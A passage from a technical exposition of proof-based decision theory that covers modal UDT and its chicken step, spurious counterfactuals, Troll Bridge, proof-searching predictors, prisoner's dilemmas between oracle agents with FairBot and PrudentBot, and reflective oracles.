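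U returns u in every model of PA in which A returns a.

A is a fixed program, but it can return different actions in different models because "A() = a" is a statement about numbers, and its truth depends on whether certain numbers encode proofs. In some models, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although no real proof corresponds to it. PA counts as inconsistent in such a model, so the oracle answers "yes" to every question there, and A acts on those answers.

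The ranks in the earlier tables classify these models. A model has rank n if □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true in it and □ⁿ⊥ is false. The standard model has no finite rank, and the agent acts in it as it does at all sufficiently high ranks. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent tests one-boxing first, it two-boxes only at rank 1. The claim that two-boxing would have paid $1,000 is therefore about models in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

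The same pattern holds whenever PA proves a utility for every action. At every rank above those used by the chicken step, the agent compares the same utilities and returns the same action. It returns any other action only at the rank where the chicken step forces it to, and at that rank PA "proves" that the agent does not take that action. So when the agent evaluates an action it will reject, it considers only models in which it takes the action *because* PA "proves" that it won't.

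Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail, and how other algorithms would be affected, if a deterministic algorithm's output were different from its actual output. No law of logic fails in these models. They differ from reality in which statements count as provable, and this affects the utilities only if U depends on what is provable.

### Nesov's claim and his second thoughts

In the discussion of the 2011 post, Nesov at first thought that the chicken step might have solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals. Since S cannot rule out any action, adding the axiom A() = a to S gives a consistent theory for every action a. That theory can be read as describing the world in which the agent does a.

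He then found the construction less interesting than he had hoped, because one can get the same effect without a chicken step. For example, if A always returns 1, one can replace it with the program that returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 otherwise. The replacement behaves the same way, but PA has a consistent theory of what follows if it returns 2.

To make this replacement, someone has to find every copy of A in the universe program, including any disguised copies inside a predictor. But the construction was meant to show how the world depends on A, and anyone who can find all the copies has already solved that problem.

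Nesov thought an agent might avoid the need to operate on the universe program by making itself incomprehensible to S, as the oracle agent does. He was unsure whether this could work from the outside, for someone who wants to know what would have happened if a given agent had acted differently but cannot change that agent. The program that always returns Low is one such agent.

### A problem that punishes provably avoided actions

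Fallenstein constructed a variant of the choice between $5 and $10 in which the strange models change the decision. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return middle
    if Provable("A() != 1"):
        return worst
    return best
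```

In formulas, with a₁ and a₂ for the two actions:

- best ↔ a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- middle ↔ a₂
- worst ↔ a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

If PA is sound, the worst outcome never occurs, because it requires the agent to take action 1 although PA proves that it doesn't. Any agent that takes action 1, such as a program that always returns 1, gets the best outcome, but modal UDT using PA takes action 2.

*Proof.* Let X be the statement "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = worst".

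1. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome. The agent's search, which runs from the best outcome down, stops there at the latest. So the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome or to the middle one.
2. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent takes action 1. PA then proves two different outcomes for action 1, and therefore proves A() ≠ 1. By the code of U, the outcome is the worst.
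3. So if PA proves X, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.
4. Since PA is sound, X is true. If the agent took action 1, it would get the worst outcome, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore takes action 2.

The calculation by rank confirms this. Both agents in the table test action 1 first, and U checks provability in PA in both cases.

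| Rank | Agent using PA | Agent using PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, worst | action 1, worst |
| 1 | action 2, middle | action 1, best |
| 2 and above | action 2, middle | action 1, best |

At rank 0 everything is provable, including "A() ≠ 1", so each agent acts on its first question and takes action 1. The outcome is the worst one. At rank 1, the agent using PA can therefore no longer prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome. It can prove that action 2 does, because it did not take action 2 at rank 0, so it takes action 2. From rank 2 on, the first implication it can prove is the true one about action 2. This agent takes action 1 only in models of rank 0, all of which have the worst outcome.

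The agent using PA+1 ignores rank 0. At rank 1 it again gets a "yes" to every question and takes action 1. But it took action 1 at rank 0, so PA does not prove that it avoids action 1, and it gets the best outcome. At higher ranks PA+1 proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome, and the agent takes it.

This success depends on the order of testing. At the lowest rank where an agent takes action 1, PA always "proves" that the agent doesn't take it, because the agent has taken only action 2 at the ranks below. The agent using PA+1 avoids this because that rank is 0, which PA+1 ignores. If it tests action 2 first, it takes action 2 at ranks 0 and 1. At rank 2 it takes action 1 and gets the worst outcome, and at every higher rank it takes action 2 again. The same thing happens to an agent that uses PA+n and tests action 2 first, however large n is. The agent using PA takes action 2 in either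 order.

The optimality theorem for modal UDT does not cover this problem because the problem is not provably extensional. In the earlier example, one program always returns 1, and the other returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 otherwise. At rank 1 both return 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second gets the worst, because the second returned 2 at rank 0. In reality, agents that take the same action in this problem get the same outcome, but PA can't prove it.

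### When the agent's own test finds no fault

Fallenstein thought this failure was more worrying than modal UDT's failure in its own evil problem, because it defeats a natural test for whether the agent's counterfactuals can be trusted.

The test applies to any agent in any universe. An action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The second condition excludes spurious counterfactuals. A problem is *fully informative* for an agent if every action leads to some outcome.

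The test gives no answer in many awkward cases, and the lack of an answer is a warning. For example, it gives no answer for actions that a constant program never takes. The problem where the better action depends on the consistency of PA is not fully informative for the agent that uses PA and tests action 1 first, because PA proves neither outcome for action 1, so there is no guarantee that the agent will do well on that problem.

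In every fully informative problem, modal UDT takes the action that leads to the best outcome, and is optimal in that sense. Its search cannot stop earlier, because PA would then prove two different outcomes for the same action. PA would therefore rule that action out, which contradicts the definition.

For the agent using PA, Fallenstein's variant is fully informative, with action 2 leading to the middle outcome and action 1 to the worst. PA rules out neither action, since the agent takes action 1 at rank 0 and action 2 at every other rank. The agent's choice therefore counts as correct under the test, although action 1 gives the best outcome to anyone who takes it.

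An evil problem produces no such conflict, because the test and intuition agree that a different action would not have helped.

Using a stronger system in the test doesn't produce the intuitive answer either. PA+1 proves that the agent using PA takes action 2, so every implication about action 1 counts as spurious and the test returns no answer. PA gives a definite answer only because it cannot prove its own consistency, and that answer comes entirely from the models in which PA is inconsistent.

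### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski describes a related problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the agent gets −10 for crossing if PA is inconsistent, 10 for crossing otherwise, and 0 for not crossing.

The essential example appeared earlier, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent there is simpler than modal UDT. In terms of the bridge, it crosses if PA proves that crossing pays 10, and otherwise it stays. PA can then reason as follows:

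1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves that crossing pays 10.
2. PA can confirm that it has this proof, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent receives 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent receives −10.

So PA proves that crossing pays −10. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing pays 10, and the agent stays.

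Demski's own proof applies Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses. A reader objected that this is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole implication "if the agent crosses, it receives −10" repairs the proof, and the argument from Gödel's theorem avoids the problem.

Unlike Fallenstein's variant, this version is provably extensional, because the troll asks only whether PA is consistent. An agent using PA+1 immediately proves that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. A troll that asked whether PA+1 is consistent would stop this agent again.

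The result also depends on the order in which the agent tests its actions. Modal UDT stays if it tests crossing first. If it tests staying first, it stays at rank 0 and crosses at rank 1, where PA is consistent and the bridge holds. PA then proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses at every higher rank. One reader of *Troll Bridge* raised a similar point about the agent's default action. Demski replied that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that the troll can adapt to the agent. For modal UDT, a suitable troll destroys the bridge if PA proves that the agent does not cross. This turns the problem into Fallenstein's variant with payoffs of 10, 0 and −10, where the agent using PA fails whichever action it tests first.

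### The case for staying off the bridge

In the simplest version, Demski objects to the agent's reasons for not crossing the bridge, but not to the decision itself. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, and an agent that acts only on proofs cannot accept a small risk. However, one would expect such an agent to be uncertain about the bridge, and it is instead certain that the bridge would collapse if it crossed. It also seems to treat the consistency of PA as something it could destroy by walking across.

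*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the fault in the first step of the proof. The proof search causes the agent to cross, so inferring from the crossing that the search succeeded means reasoning from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but the post calls it "causally backwards" and denies that it describes the world in which the agent crosses. In causal models, one evaluates an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects, but nobody has a comparably good operation for logical facts.

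Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent, and one restated the proof in ordinary language: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge will collapse. This reasoning sounds sane because an agent with this code crosses only if PA is inconsistent, so anyone who saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect a collapse. The defence doesn't require the agent to control arithmetic, since crossing would be a symptom of the inconsistency, not its cause.

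Another reader accepted the inference for an observer but argued that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its action would cause. Demski agreed and illustrated the danger with chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The player then rejects a winning move because of what it would suggest about their skill.

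When pressed on the example, Demski conceded that if there are independent grounds for thinking a move is a mistake, it makes sense to expect more mistakes from someone who plays it. The reasoning is circular only if those expected mistakes are the sole reason for calling the move bad. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning is not circular, because the agent has an independent reason to stay, which is that it can never prove the bridge safe.

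He did not extend this concession to an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to everything provable. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, stays if its probability of staying is 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if they tie. The first two rules are a probabilistic chicken step, and the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses under the first rule. Suppose it is provable that crossing gives a utility of −10. The agent then expects less utility from crossing than from staying, so it could cross only under the first rule, and the troll would destroy the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing gives −10, so the agent stays.

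This proof doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Even if the agent would lose only 0.000001 in a collapse and gain 10 by crossing safely, it would still stay, however confident it was in its own consistency. Demski considers this an outright mistake. The earlier defence is still partly right, because an agent with exactly this code would cross only under the rule that the troll punishes. But that is a reason to want different code, since a program that simply crosses gets 10.

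*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the difficulty with the chicken step as a dilemma about how an agent should respond to a proof that it will take some action. An agent that goes along with the proof is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and one that is willing to defy it is vulnerable to troll bridges. Demski does not recommend dropping the chicken step, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. He leaves open that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents will have to live with it.

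In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes to separate what an agent expects *if it learns* that it crosses from what it expects *as a result of* crossing. The two expectations should agree in practice, but a proof about the first need not change the second. Suppose an agent expects crossing to result in 10. If it found a proof that crossing results in −10, it could still expect 10 and cross anyway, for a reason that the troll does not punish. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so the Löbian argument fails and the agent never finds such a proof. Demski had not yet worked out a theory in which the two expectations reliably agree.

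A troll could respond by destroying the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski accepts that nobody should cross that bridge. This troll punishes every agent that does not treat its own actions as evidence, and agents that do treat them as evidence already refuse to cross. In the original problem, it seems that the agent could cross safely, but this troll removes that possibility.

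## Environments whose other parts also consult an oracle

In the universe program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a call to A, so PA can prove that the prediction matches the choice without proving what either one is. But a predictor, or another player in a game, may reason about the agent instead of running it. If it does so by asking an oracle what PA proves, the oracle agent can lose the million dollars, and sometimes it returns no action.

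### A predictor that looks for a proof

Suppose the predictor fills the big box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes:

```
def U():
    small = 1000
    big = 1000000 if Provable("A() == 1") else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return big
    return small + big
```

A program that always returns 1 gets $1,000,000, because PA proves what it returns. The oracle agent cannot get this amount, because its chicken step prevents PA from proving A() = 1. The big box is therefore empty whatever the agent does.

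PA cannot prove that the box is empty, however, because it cannot prove that it lacks a proof of A() = 1. The calculation by rank shows what this does to an agent that tests one-boxing first:

| Rank | Does PA prove A() = 1? | A returns | U returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | yes | 2 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 and above | no | nothing | nothing |

The chicken step makes the agent one-box at rank 0 and two-box at rank 1. At rank 1 the big box is full, because the agent one-boxed at rank 0, the only lower rank. At rank 2 the agent therefore compares 1,000,000 for one-boxing with 1,001,000 for two-boxing. It takes both boxes, but the big one is empty. From rank 3 on, two-boxing has yielded two different amounts at lower ranks, so PA proves no single utility for it and the agent breaks down.

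Testing two-boxing first does not help. The agent then two-boxes and gets $1,001,000 at rank 0, one-boxes and gets nothing at rank 1, two-boxes and gets $1,000 at rank 2, and breaks down from rank 3 on.

Versions of the agent that always return an action do slightly better. An agent that keeps the chicken step but compares the highest *lower bounds* that PA proves for each action two-boxes and gets $1,000. Modal UDT gets either $1,000 or nothing, depending on its default action and the order in which it tests the actions.

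Giving the predictor more axioms doesn't help either. If it uses PA+m, with m at least 1, it "proves" everything at ranks up to m, so the agent that tests one-boxing first two-boxes at every rank from 1 to m and finds the big box full each time. At rank m + 1 the agent still two-boxes, but the big box is empty. From rank m + 2 on, the agent breaks down.

The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't apply here because U mentions the agent's action inside a box. One could still hope that some cleverer decision theory does as well as possible on all problems of this kind. Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff ruled this out with a pair of very simple universes, each with two actions and a good and a bad outcome:

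- In one universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and bad otherwise.
- In the other, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 2, and bad otherwise.

In each universe, some constant program gets the good outcome, but no modal decision theory gets it in both. Such a theory depends on the universe only through questions about what is provable, and at rank 0 the answer to every question is "yes". It therefore takes the same action in both universes at rank 0. If this is action 1, PA does not prove that the agent takes action 2, so the outcome in the second universe is bad. If it is action 2, the outcome in the first universe is bad for the same reason.

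This proof applies to agents with and without a chicken step. Modal UDT gets the good outcome only in the universe that rewards the action it tests first.

### Two players with the same code

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty, because each player's payoff depends on an action that the other player chooses with an oracle. In the following examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate (C) and 0 if both defect (D). If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

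If U calls the same program twice, PA proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, and the proof that the agent one-boxes carries over. Nisan treats a slightly harder case, in which the players share their code but each also receives a number, 0 or 1, that identifies the player whose payoff it should maximize. The two players, A₀ and A₁, ask the oracle different questions, so it is no longer obvious that they return the same action.

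Each player follows four rules in order:

1. If PA proves that the player cooperates, defect.
2. If PA proves that the player defects, cooperate.
3. If PA proves that cooperating pays this player a, that defecting pays b, and a is greater than b, cooperate.
4. Otherwise, defect.

The first two rules are the chicken step, which tests D before C. The proof that both players cooperate assumes that PA+1 is consistent, so neither chicken step returns an action.

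*Proof.*

1. Suppose PA+1 is consistent and A₀ cooperates. By the third rule, PA proves that cooperating pays A₀ some amount a and defecting pays it a smaller amount b.
2. Cooperating can pay only 1 or −1, and defecting only 2 or 0. If a or b were any other number, PA would rule out the corresponding action and PA+1 would be inconsistent. The only remaining pair with a greater than b is a = 1 and b = 0.
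3. Cooperating pays 1 only if the other player cooperates, and defecting pays 0 only if the other player defects. PA therefore proves A₀ = A₁.
4. It follows that PA proves the same two payoffs for A₁, so A₁ cooperates as well. The argument also works with the players exchanged, so if PA+1 is consistent, the players take the same action.
5. If PA is inconsistent, both players defect by the first rule. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both cooperate by the second.
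6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves A₀ = A₁ without any assumption. It therefore proves that cooperating pays each player 1 and that defecting pays 0. Since PA+1 is in fact consistent, both players reach the third rule and cooperate.

Nisan's original proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev commented that a properly defined agent shouldn't need it, and suspected that the definition treated C and D unequally by accident. The definition does treat them unequally, since the agent defects unless it has a reason to cooperate. Nisan nevertheless found the proof above for the same agent.

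Because of this inequality, Nisan also checked the game with the labels C and D swapped, so that the default action benefits both players. The players then need no proof that their default is better, but one has to show that PA does not also prove misleading payoffs that would trigger the third rule. PA does not, because if it proved a second payoff for either action, it could rule out that action.

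In step 4, the players need not have equal payoffs, as long as both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Players who disagree about which shared action is better do worse. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. Each gets 2 if they go together to their own favourite event, 1 if they go together to the other one, and 0 if they spend the evening apart. Both players are agents of the 2011 kind that test the opera first. They go to the opera together at rank 0 and to the match at rank 1. At rank 2 each goes to their own favourite event, expecting 2, and gets 0. From rank 3 on, both break down.

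In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called games with equal payoffs and identical programs trivial with an oracle. He thought games between different programs were moderately difficult, and that he and Nesov had "no foothold at all" on games between players with different payoffs.

### Players that test their actions in a different order

Slepnev's description of the agent does not specify the order in which the chicken step tests the actions, so two programs that fit the description can differ in this order. In 2013 Karl showed that the order can matter a great deal, although it had seemed unimportant in general and doesn't affect the final choice in the original Newcomb's problem.

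Let A and B be identical programs, except that A tests C first and B tests D first. Each program needs a provable utility for both of its actions.

| Rank | A | B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | D | C | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | D | D | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and above | breaks down | breaks down | none | none |

At ranks 0 and 1, the chicken steps make the players take opposite actions. So when they compare utilities at rank 2, each has seen only that cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields 2. Both defect and get 0. After that, defecting has no single provable utility, and both players' decision procedures fail.

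Each program would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The chicken steps of A and B return an action in the same circumstances, but they test different actions first. Step 5 of Nisan's proof, where both players take the same action whenever PA or PA+1 is inconsistent, therefore fails for A and B.

Karl's argument uses only models of rank 0, those in which PA is inconsistent. He uses different payoffs, with 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In a model of rank 0, the player that tests D first defects and gets 5, while the other cooperates and gets 0. PA cannot prove anything that is false in one of its models, so 5 is the only payoff it could prove for the first player's defection. That player gets 5 only if the other cooperates. But the only payoff PA could prove for the other's cooperation is 0, the worst in the game, so the other never chooses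 to cooperate. The player that tests D first must therefore break down. The calculation by rank also shows that the other player breaks down.

The argument shows that, for agents of this kind, the only utility PA can prove for the action tested first is the one that would result if PA were inconsistent and every oracle in the universe answered "yes" to every question. If the action would actually have a different utility, the agent cannot find it.

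A stronger system does not remove the restriction. If both players use PA+n, A cooperates and B defects at every rank up to n, and the rest of the table shifts n ranks later. An agent that compares provable lower bounds avoids breaking down. But when two such agents with different test orders play each other, they can prove only that cooperating yields at least −1 and defecting at least 0, so both defect. Both do worse than they would against their own copies, with which they would cooperate.

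Modal UDT does not break down either, but its result is no more sensible. If one copy tests C first and the other tests D first, neither can prove a payoff for any action from rank 4 on, so both take their default actions. If each copy's default is the action it tests first, the copy that tests C first cooperates and the other defects.

### Attempted repairs

Wei Dai suggested replacing the chicken step with a stronger oracle, one that finds the final output of a process that may revise its answer any number of times before settling. The agent would go through all theorems of the form "if I take action a, the utility is at least u" and return the action with the highest u, or an error if there was no highest u. It would not need a finite list of actions or an arbitrary time limit.

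Karl showed that the agent always returns an error. If PA proves that it will, then PA also proves that the agent takes none of its actions, and hence that every action yields at least u, for every number u. There is no highest u, so the agent returns an error. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error. Wei Dai agreed and did not see how to avoid the problem without something equivalent to a chicken step.

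He next suggested that the agent stop testing the actions one at a time and instead go through all of PA's theorems, returning a as soon as it reached one of the form A() ≠ a. This removes the order of the actions from the code, but two agents may still go through the theorems in different orders. Karl replied that they would cooperate if PA could prove that, whenever both find such theorems, the first ones they find rule out the same action. Otherwise there is a model of PA in which the agents take different actions, and the original problem returns.

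He argued more generally that any agent of this kind depends on what happens in models where everything is provable. PA cannot exclude those models, so changing the search can only change what the agents do in them.

### Programs that cooperate despite different code

Two programs can cooperate even if their source code differs. FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Consider two FairBots written in different programming languages. Let p state that the first cooperates, and q that the second does. From their code, PA proves □p → q and □q → p. PA therefore proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q, so both FairBots cooperate.

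The two FairBots can use different formal systems. They still cooperate if one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because each system proves everything that PA proves.

This works because every FairBot cooperates when the oracle answers "yes" to everything, so all FairBots take the same action at rank 0, however they are written. The oracle agent instead takes whichever action its code tests first. FairBot is reliable because its code singles out cooperation from the start, whereas the oracle agent is meant to work out from the payoffs which action is better.

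FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it passes up the higher payoff for defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, avoids this with a second test. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. Someone still had to choose these tests with the prisoner's dilemma in mind.

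When the oracle agent plays against FairBot, it faces the proof-searching predictor again. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the agent cooperates, but the chicken step prevents such a proof. If the agent tests C first, it gets 1 for cooperating at rank 0, 2 for defecting at rank 1, and 0 for defecting at rank 2 before breaking down.

A reader of the 2011 post asked about an opponent B that cooperates exactly when PA proves A() = B(). Slepnev first answered that A would break down and B would defect, but he withdrew his proof when the reader found a mistake in it. The calculation by rank confirms his answer if B has no chicken step. The reader then explained that B was supposed to have one. In that case, if both players test their actions in the same order, they match at ranks 0 and 1 and cooperate from rank 2 on. If their orders differ, PA cannot prove that they match, so B defects and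 A breaks down.

### Why the utilities become unprovable

The agent's guarantee requires a transparent universe, in which PA proves a utility for every action. In the original Newcomb's problem, given an action, the rest of U is an ordinary calculation. In a game between A and B, the utility of A's action also depends on B's action, which depends on an oracle's answers. To derive B's action, PA would have to prove that the oracle answers "no" to at least some of B's questions, but PA cannot prove any "no" answer.

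The universe can still be transparent if the low ranks don't matter. When both players have the same code and test order, a proof in PA doesn't need the oracle's answers to B's questions, because its answers to A's questions lead to the same action. If their test orders are different, the players' actions differ at exactly the ranks that PA cannot exclude.

One might expect stronger axioms to solve at least the predictor's side of the problem. PA+100, for example, can prove that PA is consistent, so it might seem able to predict any agent that uses only PA. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that it can't if the universe refers to the prediction. Suppose that action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 5. Modal UDT using PA and testing action 1 first behaves as follows:

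| Rank | Does PA+100 prove A() = 2? | A returns | U returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | yes | 1 | 10 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 102 and above | no | 2 | 5 |

The agent actually takes action 2, and PA+102 proves this. PA+100 does not, because the agent takes action 1 at ranks 100 and 101. PA does not prove that PA+100 is consistent, and if PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything and action 1 would yield 10. The escalating version of the agent, which uses a stronger system for each new search, takes the same actions. Replacing 100 with any larger number gives a problem in which the stronger predictor also fails. Even when the predictor's system proves what the escalating agent will do, a constant program can sometimes get a better outcome.

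### What it takes to predict the agent

A predictor that runs A avoids these difficulties. The universe program needs a halting oracle to run A, because A calls one, but it needs nothing stronger as long as A returns an action. A uses the oracle only to check whether ordinary proof searches halt, so the universe program can pass A's queries to the same oracle.

A predictor that reasons about A needs the oracle's negative answers as axioms. Each negative answer means that no number encodes a proof of a certain statement. This is a Π₁ statement, which is a statement that every number passes some test an ordinary program can carry out. PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. It can prove every step of A's run, because each "yes" can be confirmed with an actual proof and each "no" is an axiom.

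No ordinary program can list these axioms, but a program with a halting oracle can recognize them and so can search for proofs in PA+Π₁. To determine whether such a search ends, a predictor needs a *second-level oracle*, which determines whether programs that use a halting oracle halt.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gives the second-level oracle to the predictor in one case and to the agent in the other. In both cases, the agent is modal UDT, and the predictor fills the big box if it finds that the agent one-boxes. The paper credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. The result is an infinite version of one in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, where one side has a limited proof search.

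**The predictor has the stronger oracle.** The predictor asks what PA+Π₁ proves, and the agent A asks an ordinary halting oracle what ZFC proves. A's action depends on finitely many answers about provability, so PA+Π₁ proves "A() = 1" exactly when A() = 1. ZFC proves this equivalence because it proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. It therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, just as if the predictor were a call to A. If ZFC is sound, the agent finds no proof of anything better and one-boxes.

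**The agent has the stronger oracle.** The agent asks what PA+Π₁ proves, and the predictor asks what ZFC proves. PA+Π₁ proves whether the box is full or empty, because that depends only on whether a certain ZFC proof exists. If the box is full, PA+Π₁ proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA+Π₁ proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and one-boxing to nothing. The agent two-boxes either way. ZFC proves that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

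The agent loses $999,000 because it can determine the prediction before it chooses. A program that always one-boxes would find the box full, because ZFC proves what that program returns. But the agent treats the box's contents as settled by arithmetic facts it can look up, so it reasons much like a causal decision theorist who has already seen inside the box.

Second-level oracles do not solve the prisoner's dilemma between equals. A player with a second-level oracle can predict a player with a halting oracle. But it would need a third-level oracle to predict another player with a second-level oracle, and so would its opponent.

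## Oracles that can answer questions about their own users

Players with equally strong halting oracles cannot predict each other, for much the same reason that no ordinary program can decide which programs halt. Suppose a program H could use a halting oracle to determine whether any program that calls the same oracle halts. Then a program D could run H on D's own code and do the opposite of what H predicts. D calls the oracle only through H, so H should be right about D, but it is wrong.

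Slepnev and Nesov's agent avoids this problem by checking only what S proves. An agent that instead works out exactly what everything in its environment will do must be more powerful than anything in that environment. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) illustrates this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that treats every program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. It needs a halting oracle to compute each program's next output bit, because some programs loop forever without producing one. Its hypotheses are programs without an oracle, so they don't include Solomonoff induction itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, predicts its environment this way, so it cannot accurately model an opponent that is also AIXI.

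Matching pennies shows that more computing power would not help. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, but then the first would have predicted tails and played tails too. Every other combination fails in the same way.

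In game theory, the solution to matching pennies is for each player to choose heads with probability ½. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to the oracle, which answers questions about probabilities and may sometimes answer at random.

### The definition of a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle O answers questions about programs that can flip coins and call O itself. A query consists of such a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

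- If P(M outputs 1) > p, then O answers 1, meaning "yes".
- If P(M outputs 1) < p, then O answers 0, meaning "no".

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability. Its answers to separate calls are independent, even if the query is the same.

For programs that may run forever, the second condition changes to "if P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p, then O answers 0". Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise loops forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for every p below 0.3 and "no" for every p above 0.5. For p from 0.3 to 0.5, the definition does not constrain its answer. The oracles that Fallenstein and colleagues construct treat M as if it output 1 with some fixed probability in this range, which in effect assigns an output to the runs that never end.

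A program can use the oracle to measure another program's probabilities by asking about p = ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range.

### A program that does the opposite

The counterpart of the program D here is a program M that queries the oracle about (M, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

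- If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer 1. Then q = 1, and M would never output 1.
- If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer 0. Then q = 0, and M would always output 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so q = ½. Every reflective oracle answers this query by tossing a fair coin, and M outputs 1 half the time. The oracle still gives reliable information about M. It always answers "yes" if any program, including M, asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and always answers "no" if the threshold is 0.51.

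### Why such an oracle exists

One program is easy to handle, but the oracle has to answer every query about every program consistently. The existence proof treats this as a fixed-point problem.

1. A *candidate* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every query, as the probability that the oracle answers 1, and to every program, as the probability that the program outputs 1.
2. Any candidate can be corrected. The corrected number for a query (M, p) is 1 if the candidate's number for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
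3. The corrected number for a program depends on its first step. If the program halts with output 1 or 0, that output is the number. If it moves to a new state, the number is the candidate's number for a program starting in that state. If it flips a coin or calls the oracle, the number is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
4. A candidate that is one of its own corrections gives a reflective oracle, because its numbers for programs then agree with what the programs do after any number of steps.

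An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a candidate exists. The theorem requires the corrections of each candidate to form a *convex* set, which means that any mixture of two corrections is also a correction. This is why the oracle has to be able to randomize. If it could answer only 0 or 1 in the case of equality, the allowed values would not form a convex set, and the program that does the opposite would have no fixed point.

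The proof also establishes the stronger result that, even if we fix the answers to any set of queries in advance, there is an oracle that gives those answers and satisfies the definition for all other queries.

### Agents on the same level as their environment

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that maximizes expected utility. Let the agent have two actions, 0 and 1, and let W(a) be a program that runs the world with the agent's action set to a. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. Define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

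(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

and outputs 0 otherwise. Averaged over any randomness in the world, this probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent is therefore a single oracle call:

```
def A():
    return O(E, 1/2)
```

Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 0.20 and 0.15. E outputs 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1) / 2 = 0.475. This is below ½, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

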